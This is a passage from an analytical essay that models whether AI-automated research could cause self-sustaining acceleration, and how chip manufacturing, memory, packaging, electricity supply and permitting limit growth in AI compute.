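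Some short tasks may also resist automation. AI models did much worse on METR's less structured tasks, and even those are tidier than real work because they have automatic scoring and a clear goal. Suppose 5 per cent of research hours go to work that AI cannot do, however short the task, such as deciding which of two teams gets the chips. The human share could then never fall below 5 per cent, and r_C would eventually drop to zero. This limit would matter sooner if σ were lower, because research output could grow to about 2,200 times its original level at σ = 0.61, but to only 72 times at σ = 0.3.

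Anthropic's overall shares allow a rough check. Tadepalli's formula implies that AI with a horizon of 320 minutes can do about half of all research work. Yet Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026, months after the release of Opus 4.5, AI completed only 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development with no more than high-level supervision. By August the figure was 26 per cent. The remaining share therefore fell from 99 to 74 per cent in five months, and at that rate it would halve every year. If 46 per cent of that decline came from software, the capability returns would be about 0.96 instead of 3.45.

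That figure should not replace Tadepalli's. The calculation counts work that AI does under closer supervision as human work, and a company needs time to hand over tasks that AI can already do. The share has also risen from almost nothing, so its average pace over five months may be slower than its current pace. But capability may be much closer to the threshold than 3.45 suggests.

### Efficiency returns of 1.07

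To measure efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly the compute AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance falls. The last column of the table gives the returns calculated from each estimate alone.

| What needs less compute | Yearly improvement | Weight | r_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open models with a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
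| Training image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only changes that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The first row comes closest to what the model requires, because it concerns running an AI model, while the other three concern training one. However, it relies on the prices of a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025. The weights are a matter of judgement, and dropping the last row would raise the combined r_E from 1.07 to about 1.2.

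r_E depends just as much on the growth of research staff, which Tadepalli divides by. He uses headcounts at leading companies, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 per cent a year, and dividing by that would put r_E above 4. There is a case for using the sector-wide figure, since open models benefit from the whole sector's research. But if experiment compute counts as a research input, inputs grew faster and r_E falls to 0.8.

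To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli drew random values for all six inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws. Only capability improved fast enough in 37 per cent, only efficiency in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. The capability returns exceeded 1 in 85 per cent of draws and the efficiency returns in 56 per cent.

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to span published estimates, and the true values may not be equally likely to fall anywhere within them. He is more confident that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, because efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of draws. But this finding depends on the high estimates of capability returns, and at Anthropic's pace of automation, capability would be the tighter constraint.

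Cunningham and colleagues found that recent models still contributed too little to research to cause a self-sustaining acceleration. This is consistent with Tadepalli's result because his conditions apply after AI systems have taken over most of the work.

### Why σ seems to matter so little

Tadepalli also calculated how much of the variance in the outcome would disappear if one input were known exactly. Knowing the growth of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the variance, while knowing σ would remove only about 2 per cent.

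But this is the σ between research tasks, which enters only the capability condition. To meet that condition, the human share must shrink by at least (1 − σ) × 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, where 0.86 is the growth of research staff. The table converts this rate into the yearly fall in the human share and the number of times the horizon must double each year.

| σ between tasks | Yearly fall in human share | Horizon doublings needed if k is 1.31 | If k is 0.52 |
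|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| 0.61 | 28% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 0.83 | 14% | 0.16 | 0.41 |

By Tadepalli's central estimates, software alone doubles the horizon about 1.3 times a year. If k is 1.31, that is fast enough at every value of σ in the table, including zero, but if k is 0.52, σ must be above about 0.46. σ therefore matters when automation is slow, but Tadepalli's central estimates imply that it is fast. Even the lowest required rate of automation in the table, 14 per cent a year, is far above the 1.7 per cent that Jones and Tonetti found for the American economy.

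Measuring one input at a time also misses much of this interaction. The five inputs other than efficiency growth account for about 16 per cent of the variance when considered separately, but 24 per cent when considered together.

The larger gap is that the model omits experiment compute. The 2 per cent therefore cannot apply to the elasticity between research labour and experiments, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate. Adding experiment compute could change the condition that is hardest to meet. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research costs, σ between labour and experiment compute is exactly 1, and better software does not make experiments cheaper, then r_E has to exceed 3. Judging by the spread of Tadepalli's simulated values, that would happen in only about 1 per cent of draws. If σ were below 1, a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop the acceleration at any plausible r_E.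 Tadepalli describes his paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute.

The model also treats an AI system whose research taste exceeds that of the best people as a more efficient version of one that matches them. But perhaps no number of average researchers could replace such a system. If AI systems developed taste that good, research could speed up more than the model allows.

### Fields of research that speed one another up

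Davidson and colleagues let the stock of chips grow. Better software can help design better chips, which run more AI researchers, who improve both software and chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which adds another feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single field could overcome them alone.

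A hypothetical example has two fields, software and chips. A 1 per cent advance in software gives AI researchers more capacity, which leads to a further 0.8 per cent advance in software and a 0.4 per cent advance in chips. A 1 per cent advance in chips leads to a further 0.5 per cent advance in chips and a 0.4 per cent advance in software. The table shows the effects of an initial 1 per cent advance in software, round by round.

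| Round | Software, without the link to chips | Software, with the link | Chips, with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 0.80% | 0.52% |
| 5 | 0.33% | 0.98% | 0.68% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 1.42% | 0.98% |

Software progress on its own fizzles out because its r is below 1, and chip progress on its own would fizzle out faster. When the two are combined, each round's advances eventually become 7.7 per cent larger than the previous round's. The growth factor, 1.077, is the largest eigenvalue of the grid of four numbers, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Growth is explosive when this eigenvalue is above 1. With a single field, the grid contains only r, so the condition becomes r > 1.

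A quicker test for two fields that would each fizzle out alone is whether the product of the two cross-effects exceeds the product of the two shortfalls from 1. Here it does, since 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.10. If software is already close to the threshold, very small cross-effects are enough. With 0.97 for software and 0.3 for chips, for example, cross-effects of 0.15 would do.

This may be why a small amount of automation outside software has a large effect in the paper's simulation. Calibrated to trends in AI progress, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors. This isn't evidence that software progress could explode by itself, because the simulation also includes gains from other fields and from a growing economy.

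Hard-to-automate tasks can weaken these links. If AI could only do a fixed share of the work in chip research, the remaining human work would eventually limit the pace of that research, and further advances in software would hardly speed it up. In the example, the two effects on chips would shrink towards zero, leaving only software's 0.8. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this finding with Jones and Tonetti's work on weak links, but the results differ partly because Jones and Tonetti's main projections use historical rates of automation.

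Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Korinek, are cautious about the result. They say that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could "in principle" trigger an intelligence explosion, but that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress. Hardware research also needs laboratories and factories, so its automation could easily be too slow even if software research is automated fast enough.

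A loop through chips also takes longer to complete than one through software. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent economic models neglect this "generation time". He also finds that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than those models suggest, and that progress can outpace exponential growth without ever becoming infinite. In the two-field example, the advances per round double after a little over nine rounds. That takes about nine months if each round lasts a month, but almost 19 years if each round lasts two years because someone has to design, manufacture and install new chips.

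## How quickly chip production can grow

Most of the models so far assume a fixed stock of chips, but Epoch AI estimates from sales data that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If research labour and compute are complements and AI systems make labour abundant, research effort can grow only as fast as compute. AI progress would then depend on how quickly a few companies can make more chips.

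### Steady growth without acceleration

A growing stock of chips might seem to make self-sustaining acceleration more likely. It doesn't, as long as compute grows at a steady rate.

If σ is below 1 and labour is already abundant, research effort (F) grows in proportion to compute (K). Software efficiency (A) eventually grows r times as fast as effort. If r is 1 and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency also grows 2.5-fold a year. This is a little below the tripling that Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent years, but the growth rate stays constant.

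At σ = 1, AI researchers add to the growth of effort. Their labour is proportional to A × K, because better software and more chips both let a company run more of them. Let g be yearly growth on a logarithmic scale and γ compute's weight. Then

g_F = γg_K + (1 − γ)(g_A + g_K) = g_K + (1 − γ)g_A

and because g_A is r times g_F,

g_A = r × g_K/(1 − r(1 − γ))

If r is 1 and γ is two-thirds, g_A is 1.5 times g_K. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency then grows about fourfold a year, again at a constant rate. For the rate to keep rising, r(1 − γ) would have to be above 1, which with this γ means an r above 3. That threshold doesn't depend on how fast compute grows, so it is the same as with a fixed stock of chips.

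Compute growth still affects how fast AI progresses. In both cases, halving its rate, g_K, would halve the long-run growth rate of efficiency. More chips could also help companies train models that can take over research sooner, and progress would speed up for a while if it started below its long-run rate.

The argument fails if the growth of compute speeds up, as it could if more capable AI brought in more revenue to spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their model and assume that 1 per cent more output leads to 1 per cent more investment in compute. That may be realistic for a single company, which can outbid its rivals. But companies together can buy only as many chips as factories make. If their combined budget doubled while chip output rose by 10 per cent, they would pay about 82 per cent more per chip.

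Part of AI companies' additional spending has already gone to the owners of existing chips instead of paying for new ones. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel puts the cost of providing an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years and says he has seen AI companies sign contracts at up to $2.40.

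### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia, Google and other companies design AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. It forms the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon, and cuts each wafer into dies, the pieces that do the computing. Other companies supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the dies quickly. TSMC then joins dies and memory in one package, usually with a technique called CoWoS. As Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

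| Component | Main makers | Recent output | How quickly makers can add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC, about 90% | 3.2 to 3.5 million a year | Two to four years for a factory, sometimes longer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion in 2025, up from $18 billion in 2024 | Several years for a factory |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | Capacity nearly doubled in 2025 |

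The output figures come from Epoch AI, and the construction times from CNAS. "Leading-edge" here means what the industry calls the 3- to 5-nanometre (nm) generations, where a smaller number means a newer process.

In July, TSMC announced a 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), up from the $52 billion to $56 billion it had planned in January (MarketBeat, *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). It is adding three 3-nm factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and building 13 factories in Taiwan for leading-edge chips and packaging over the next several years. It also added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. When an analyst asked for the schedule, chief executive C. C. Wei said it would depend on the market.

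Customers have already claimed much of this capacity. CNAS reports that TSMC's 2-nm production is booked through 2028, and that its fourth Arizona factory was fully booked before construction began.

A leading-edge factory also needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It sold 44 in 2024, but in 2022 it had announced plans to be able to build 90 a year by 2025 or 2026. Its 2024 sales therefore partly reflect demand from chipmakers, not just ASML's production capacity.

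TSMC and Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, disagree about how soon these machines could become a bottleneck. TSMC says it prepares capacity with its equipment suppliers well in advance and foresees no bottleneck to its expansion. Patel expects ASML to be the main constraint on AI compute by 2030. Both could be right, since TSMC was talking about its current plans, and a growing AI industry may need a much larger expansion.

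Memory production is harder to expand than the doubling of HBM sales suggests. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so a factory that switches to HBM makes much less memory in total. Each generation of AI chips also needs more HBM than the last. Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. Some memory prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025. Memory makers raised investment again in 2026, but according to CNAS the new factories will take years to open.

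Packaging capacity has grown fastest. At the end of 2023, TSMC could package only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month, which CNAS says limited AI chip production. Capacity had grown nearly fivefold by the end of 2025, but a packaging shortage still reportedly led analysts to lower their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million.

### One factory in Arizona

TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about four and a half years from the decision to volume production.

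| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC announces the factory | May 2020 | – |
| Construction begins | April 2021 | 11 months |
| First machines arrive | December 2022 | 20 months |
| Volume production begins | Last quarter of 2024 | About 2 years |

TSMC was already making similar chips in Taiwan, so it did not have to invent a process for this factory. According to Wei, there are no shortcuts to developing a new generation, building capacity for it and reaching volume production, which together now take five to seven years.

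More money could have shortened the first step most easily. A company that is confident of future demand can buy land, obtain permits and prepare sites before it has orders. It can also hire more builders, but the clean room, which is needed because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip, still has to be built in sequence. CNAS considers clean room construction a main reason chip production responds slowly to demand.

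Installing the machines depends on suppliers and skilled workers. In 2023 TSMC postponed the Arizona factory's opening because it could not find enough workers experienced in installing such equipment. Higher pay can attract workers from other projects, but training new ones takes time. A chipmaker can also pay for machines early, though ASML and its suppliers may need new production lines to deliver them sooner.

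AI could probably help most with the last step, in which engineers tune hundreds of operations until enough of the dies work. They process test wafers, measure the results and adjust the settings. If this takes ten consecutive rounds and a wafer needs two months to go through the factory, tuning takes 20 months plus the time engineers spend thinking. Instant analysis would remove only the thinking time. Better predictions could save much more, because a factory that needed five rounds instead of ten would be ready ten months earlier. AI researchers face a similar wait for long training runs.

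### What the market looks like three years later

At 3.3-fold a year, AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. A factory that takes three years to build therefore opens when total capacity is about 35 times as large as on the day of the decision:

2^(36/7) ≈ 35

Over the four and a half years that the Arizona factory took, the same rate gives a factor of about 210.

These numbers overstate how fast factories must increase production, which depends on growth in sales of new chips, not in the accumulated stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate, sales grow about 16-fold in three years. The seven-month doubling time reflects faster growth because it includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth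 has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The performance of an AI chip has also improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, or about fourfold over three years. At that rate, increasing computing power 16-fold in three years requires only about four times as many chips. Wafer demand grows somewhat more, because part of the improvement came from putting more silicon into each chip. Quadrupling chip production in three years is still difficult for an industry that needs two to four years to build a factory, but it is a much smaller task than multiplying production by 35.

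Companies place orders far ahead for the same reason. Patel estimates that a big part of the roughly $180 billion Google planned to spend in 2026 was for later years, including data centres for 2027 and deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Forecasters who convert this year's spending directly into this year's compute will overestimate it.

### Taking wafers from phones

AI compute multiplied in 2023 and 2024, even though TSMC and the large memory makers spent less on capital investment in those years than in 2022. This was possible because AI chips had used only a small share of the industry's output, and their designers could outbid phone makers for existing capacity.

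Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of CoWoS packaging and HBM for their AI chips, but only about 12 per cent of leading-edge wafers. That seemed to leave plenty of wafers that could be diverted to AI chips. If the four companies' use of these wafers grew 1.6-fold a year, it would take about four and a half years to reach the world's total 2025 output. At 2.5-fold a year, it would take a little over two years.

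The real margin is smaller because the estimate of 12 per cent leaves out the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres also need, many of which come from the same factories. The estimate also averages over several generations, while the newest AI chips from Nvidia and Google all need TSMC's 3-nm lines. Those lines ran at around 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year they have run at or above 100 per cent, which CNAS says TSMC achieved partly by delaying maintenance.

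TSMC's accounts suggest that it cannot shift much more capacity from phone chips to AI chips. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips as well as processors for PCs and servers, brought in 66 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 22 per cent. If all the smartphone revenue became computing revenue, computing revenue would rise by a third. That is less than two quarters of growth at the 20 per cent rate recorded that quarter. TSMC is also unlikely to abandon phones, since it reserves capacity for dependable customers such as Apple even when AI companies would pay more.

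Diverting ordinary memory to AI would not help much either. AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the type of memory that HBM is built from, so even taking all the DRAM that other buyers use would less than double AI's supply. Analysts expected the shortage to shrink the PC market by 11 per cent and the smartphone market by 13 per cent in 2026.

AI chips now compete for the same production capacity. In March 2026, when it was unclear whether Nvidia could sell its older H200 chip to China, the company moved the capacity it had reserved at TSMC to its new Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and did not get it. In 2024 and 2025, companies had more often run short of electricity for their data centres, but CNAS concludes that chips became the tightest constraint in 2026.

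### The case for a faster response

Past lead times may be a poor guide to how quickly chip production can grow, because chipmakers deliberately limited expansion. After the pandemic shortages, they built factories to meet orders that turned out to be inflated, since customers had ordered the same chips more than once to be sure of getting some. The memory industry had more than 20 large manufacturers in the 1990s, but after repeated gluts and bankruptcies only three main ones remain. Wei has said he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI would last. Much of the 2026 shortage therefore results from decisions companies made several years earlier, when they expected to sell far fewer AI chips.

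Chipmakers are much less cautious now. TSMC raised its capital budget by about $8 billion within six months, and its expected revenue growth for 2026 rose from around 30 per cent to slightly above 40. It expects to invest far more over the next three years than over the past three. AI companies can reduce the risk to their suppliers by committing early. OpenAI, for example, has signed five-year contracts for most of its compute.

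A long lead time does not limit how fast chip production can grow once the investment is under way. Suppose every factory takes three years to build. If chipmakers start one this year, two next year and four the year after, then one factory will open three years from now, two the year after and four the year after that. The number of openings doubles every year, just as it would if construction took a month. The lead time does force chipmakers to decide how much to build before they can see the demand, but this matters much less if AI companies guarantee to buy the output.

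Existing factories can increase output sooner than new ones. TSMC is converting 5-nm machines to make 3-nm chips, shifting work between chip generations, and getting more wafers out of each factory. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's AI chips by about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful. A single company can grow at its competitors' expense, but Broadcom's increase shows that output can change quickly within the existing supply chain.

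Better chip designs can also help, but they help some uses more than others. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the basic computing power of the same chips grew only 2.6-fold. The speed of running a trained model depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data from its memory, so faster memory adds a lot of capacity to run agents. Such improvements would increase the supply of AI researchers faster than the supply of experiments for them to run. If researchers and experiments are complements, much of the gain would be wasted.

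The fivefold growth of packaging is the best evidence for a fast response, because it happened within two years of a serious shortage. But packaging uses far less precise equipment than wafer production, and TSMC started from a small base. Leading-edge wafer production has no record of comparable growth. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by somewhat more than 55 per cent a year from 2024 to 2029. If wafer prices do not fall, the number of chips can grow at most about that fast. If chips also improve 1.6-fold a year, computing power would grow up to 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as it does now.

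TSMC has raised its plans since then, so that forecast may prove too low. But AI compute can grow faster than it does today only if memory makers expand just as quickly. In April 2026 Wei expected TSMC's supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the chief executive of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

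## How quickly power for data centres can grow

Chips need electricity to run, and extra electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips, so the elasticity of substitution between the two is close to zero, as it is for excavators and their drivers. If the power supply grows more slowly than chip production, AI companies will own chips they cannot power.

The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so a company with a fixed power supply could raise its compute by roughly that much each year by replacing old chips. But the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, which requires about 2.4 times as much power each year even with these efficiency gains.

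### How much power AI needs

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power capacity was Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data-centre figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and electrical losses typically add 20 to 40 per cent at peak. Epoch AI estimates many of these figures from visible cooling equipment and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could be wrong.

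The power capacity of the largest single data centre site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would reach about 3.6 gigawatts (GW) by spring 2028. The largest project on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach only 2.3 GW by then. However, the list includes projects only once construction has started, so a company that began building soon might still overtake Fairwater.

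A single training run needs much less. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs drew more than 100 MW, and that their power draw had grown 2.2-fold a year and would reach 4 to 16 GW in 2030. According to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, the largest known run still drew only a little over 100 MW in August 2026, about 20 times as much as GPT-3's in 2020. Draw therefore grew only about 1.6-fold a year, but this figure leaves out any model whose power use nobody has estimated.

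AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Forecasts of total demand vary widely. According to the America First Policy Institute, the US Department of Energy found projections that American data centres would add 35 to 108 GW of demand by 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), of Patel's research firm SemiAnalysis, expect much more in *US Grid Constraints*. They forecast that the capacity American data centres add each year will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW a year by 2030. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 GW a year that operators can count on at peak demand, rising to a little over 20 GW a year by the end of the decade. Factories and other customers will need some of that.

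### Lead times

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but most ways of powering them take longer. In the table, the figures for gas and grid power come from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, the range for new nuclear plants and transmission lines comes from the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, and the dates for individual reactors come from OraCore.

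| Source of power | When it can deliver | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Often 2029 or 2030, after utilities had promised 2027 | Too few transformers and circuit breakers, little spare generating capacity |
| Large gas power station | 4 to 6 years | Turbines and transformers each take 3 to 4 years to arrive |
| Small gas turbines, engines or fuel cells on site | 2027 or 2028, for requests made by mid-2026 | Higher costs, air permits |
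| Solar with batteries | 5 to 10 years if it needs new transmission lines | Nights and cloudy weeks |
| Restarted nuclear plant | 2027 at the earliest for Three Mile Island | Few plants to restart |
| New nuclear plant | 5 to 10 years; 2030 for Google's first reactor from Kairos | Approval and construction |

Orders for large gas turbines already stretch into the next decade. GE Vernova (2026), a leading manufacturer, had orders and reservations for 122 GW from data centres and other customers at the end of September 2026, up from 116 GW three months earlier. It plans to be able to build 30 GW a year by 2030, and at that rate the 122 GW would take about four years to deliver. Its chief executive said in December that the company was selling slots for 2032 and could be sold out through that year by the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250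 Billion Backlog by 2027*.

Solar panels and batteries are quicker to make, but a data centre needs power all night. If panels produce a fifth of their rated power on average, a data centre that constantly draws 1 GW needs at least 5 GW of panels, plus batteries that can supply about 16 GWh on a long night. Getting through several cloudy days would take more panels and batteries, or a backup gas plant. Adding batteries to the grid also helps less and less, because once there are enough four-hour batteries to cover short peaks, the remaining risk is shortages that last longer than four hours.

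Buying power from an existing nuclear plant avoids the wait for construction. Amazon has a 20-year contract for 1,200 MW at a site next to the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, though it will not receive the full amount until 2032. Such deals add no electricity to the system, because other customers were already using the plant's output.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity and that the problem is getting it to data centres. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the grid's spare capacity will run out by 2027. Both claims can be true, because a grid that is full on the hottest afternoon of the year has plenty of power to spare at most other times. If data centres could cut their use for a limited number of hours a year, the existing grid could supply tens of gigawatts more. Texas has adopted rules that allow a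 version of this. A data centre that uses 1,000 MW can connect if it agrees never to take more than 100 MW from the grid, and it can generate the rest itself.

### Paying more for faster power

xAI has bought its own gas turbines. The Korean manufacturer Doosan is supplying it with about 2 GW of them, according to TBPN Digest (2026). That is roughly what Colossus 2 would need at its planned size of 1,531 MW of computing hardware, since cooling and losses could bring the total to 2.1 GW.

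Power from a company's own plant usually costs more than power from the grid. Small generators burn more gas per unit of electricity than the large power stations that take four to six years to build. The company also has to buy its own spare generators, while grid customers share theirs.

AI companies have reduced the second cost by accepting more interruptions. Data centres traditionally aimed to run 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Many of Meta's AI data centres aim for 99 per cent, which allows up to three and a half days, and have no backup generators. Backup generators cost about $1 million per megawatt, so a site the size of Colossus 2 could save more than $1 billion by leaving them out.

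Electricity is also a small part of the cost of computing. New Carlisle, which has about a gigawatt of capacity, cost around $35 billion, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Tech Jacks Solutions cites. At the same cost per megawatt, Colossus 2 would have cost $33 billion, or $6.6 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. The table adds the cost of electricity at three illustrative prices, assuming that the site runs at full power all year and that cooling and losses add 40 per cent.

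| Price per megawatt-hour | Electricity per year | Equipment and electricity per year | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.7 billion | $7.3 billion | – |
| $120 | $1.4 billion | $8.0 billion | 10% |
| $240 | $2.8 billion | $9.4 billion | 29% |

Doubling the price of electricity would cost about $0.7 billion a year, while leaving the equipment idle for a year to wait for grid power would waste $6.6 billion. A company that expected the delay could buy its chips later, but it would still lose a year of revenue, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate at tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt for Anthropic.

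Paying more brings power sooner only if a supplier can deliver sooner. When one company outbids another for a turbine already on the production line, the number of turbines stays the same. If supply can't grow, electricity is worth more than its small share of costs suggests, because 1 per cent less power means 1 per cent less computing.

So far companies have got around the shortage of large gas turbines by finding other suppliers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that this proved far easier than many had feared. According to TBPN Digest, at least 12 manufacturers have each won orders for more than 400 MW of on-site gas power for American data centres. GE Vernova's new contracts cost only 10 to 20 per cent more than a year earlier, and prices would probably have risen further if buyers had had no alternative. But the number of suppliers cannot grow quickly, because developing a new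 turbine takes seven to ten years.

### Permits and local opposition

A company that has money and turbines still needs permission to run the turbines. Getting on-site gas plants approved had been comparatively easy in Texas, but in 2026 the state stopped both grid connections and permits for data centres.

By August, companies had asked the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, to connect more than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres. The requests totalled 474 GW, over five times the grid's record demand. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit. In response, ERCOT suspended its first group study of large projects and its approvals for switching on data centres of 75 MW or more, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

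This left companies free to generate their own power until 21 September, when Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres as well. Gas turbines need air permits, so the second order also affected projects that planned to operate off the grid. The regulator resumed normal reviews eight weeks later, on 16 November. Its first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). As of 28 November, the pause on grid connections showed no sign of ending, and ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December.

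Much of the 474 GW was never going to be built, since companies often apply in several places for the same project. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects with 66 GW in its top category and excluded 373 projects with 302 GW from the study. The pause also did little to stop projects that were nearly finished. By 10 September Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Abilene site, which it is developing for OpenAI, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November.

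The next interruption could last longer. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. She takes office in January 2027. Residents near several planned sites object to the noise, pollution and water use, and activists in Cameron County protested against the SpaceX project before the state approved it.

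Opposition can also stop the power stations that data centres need. Since 2020, developers in PJM, the grid that covers much of the eastern United States, have abandoned about 24 GW of generation projects that had signed connection agreements. The main reasons were refused permits, late equipment and failed financing. Between January 2023 and January 2026, permitting caused 29 per cent of changes to project schedules there, and supply delays caused 23 per cent.

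### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculate how much a shortage of compute would delay AI progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute, T, and algorithmic efficiency, A. They assume that A improves through experiments alone, so research effort equals experiment compute, K. This assumption matches a CES function with σ below 1 once labour is abundant, and it rules out self-sustaining acceleration from software.

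In the long run A grows r times as fast as K, which gives

g_horizon = η × (g_T + r × g_K)

Here g is yearly growth on a logarithmic scale, and η (eta) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate η at 0.454 and r at about 0.95. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

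This requires η to stay constant as models get larger. To check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms. A single value of η explained 91 per cent of the variation in horizons within the families, though the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

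OpenAI's own spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In a forecast based on those projections, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach an 80 per cent success rate on these tasks seven years later than the past trend suggests.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months before 2028 and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone four doublings beyond the 2028 level arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings beyond it arrives 56 months late. The delays also grow if larger models gain less from extra compute. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, week-long tasks come seven years late instead of two.

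The forecast's dates are probably too late, because it starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, whereas METR found a doubling time of 131 days in data since 2023. The faster pace also raises doubts about the proportional relationship, which would require growth in compute to have sped up as much as growth in the horizon did.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers, with σ equal to 1 and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. They gave labour a weight of two-thirds, which Ho and Whitfill had given to compute, but swapping the weights barely changes the result. The slowdown stays close to 50 per cent mainly because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

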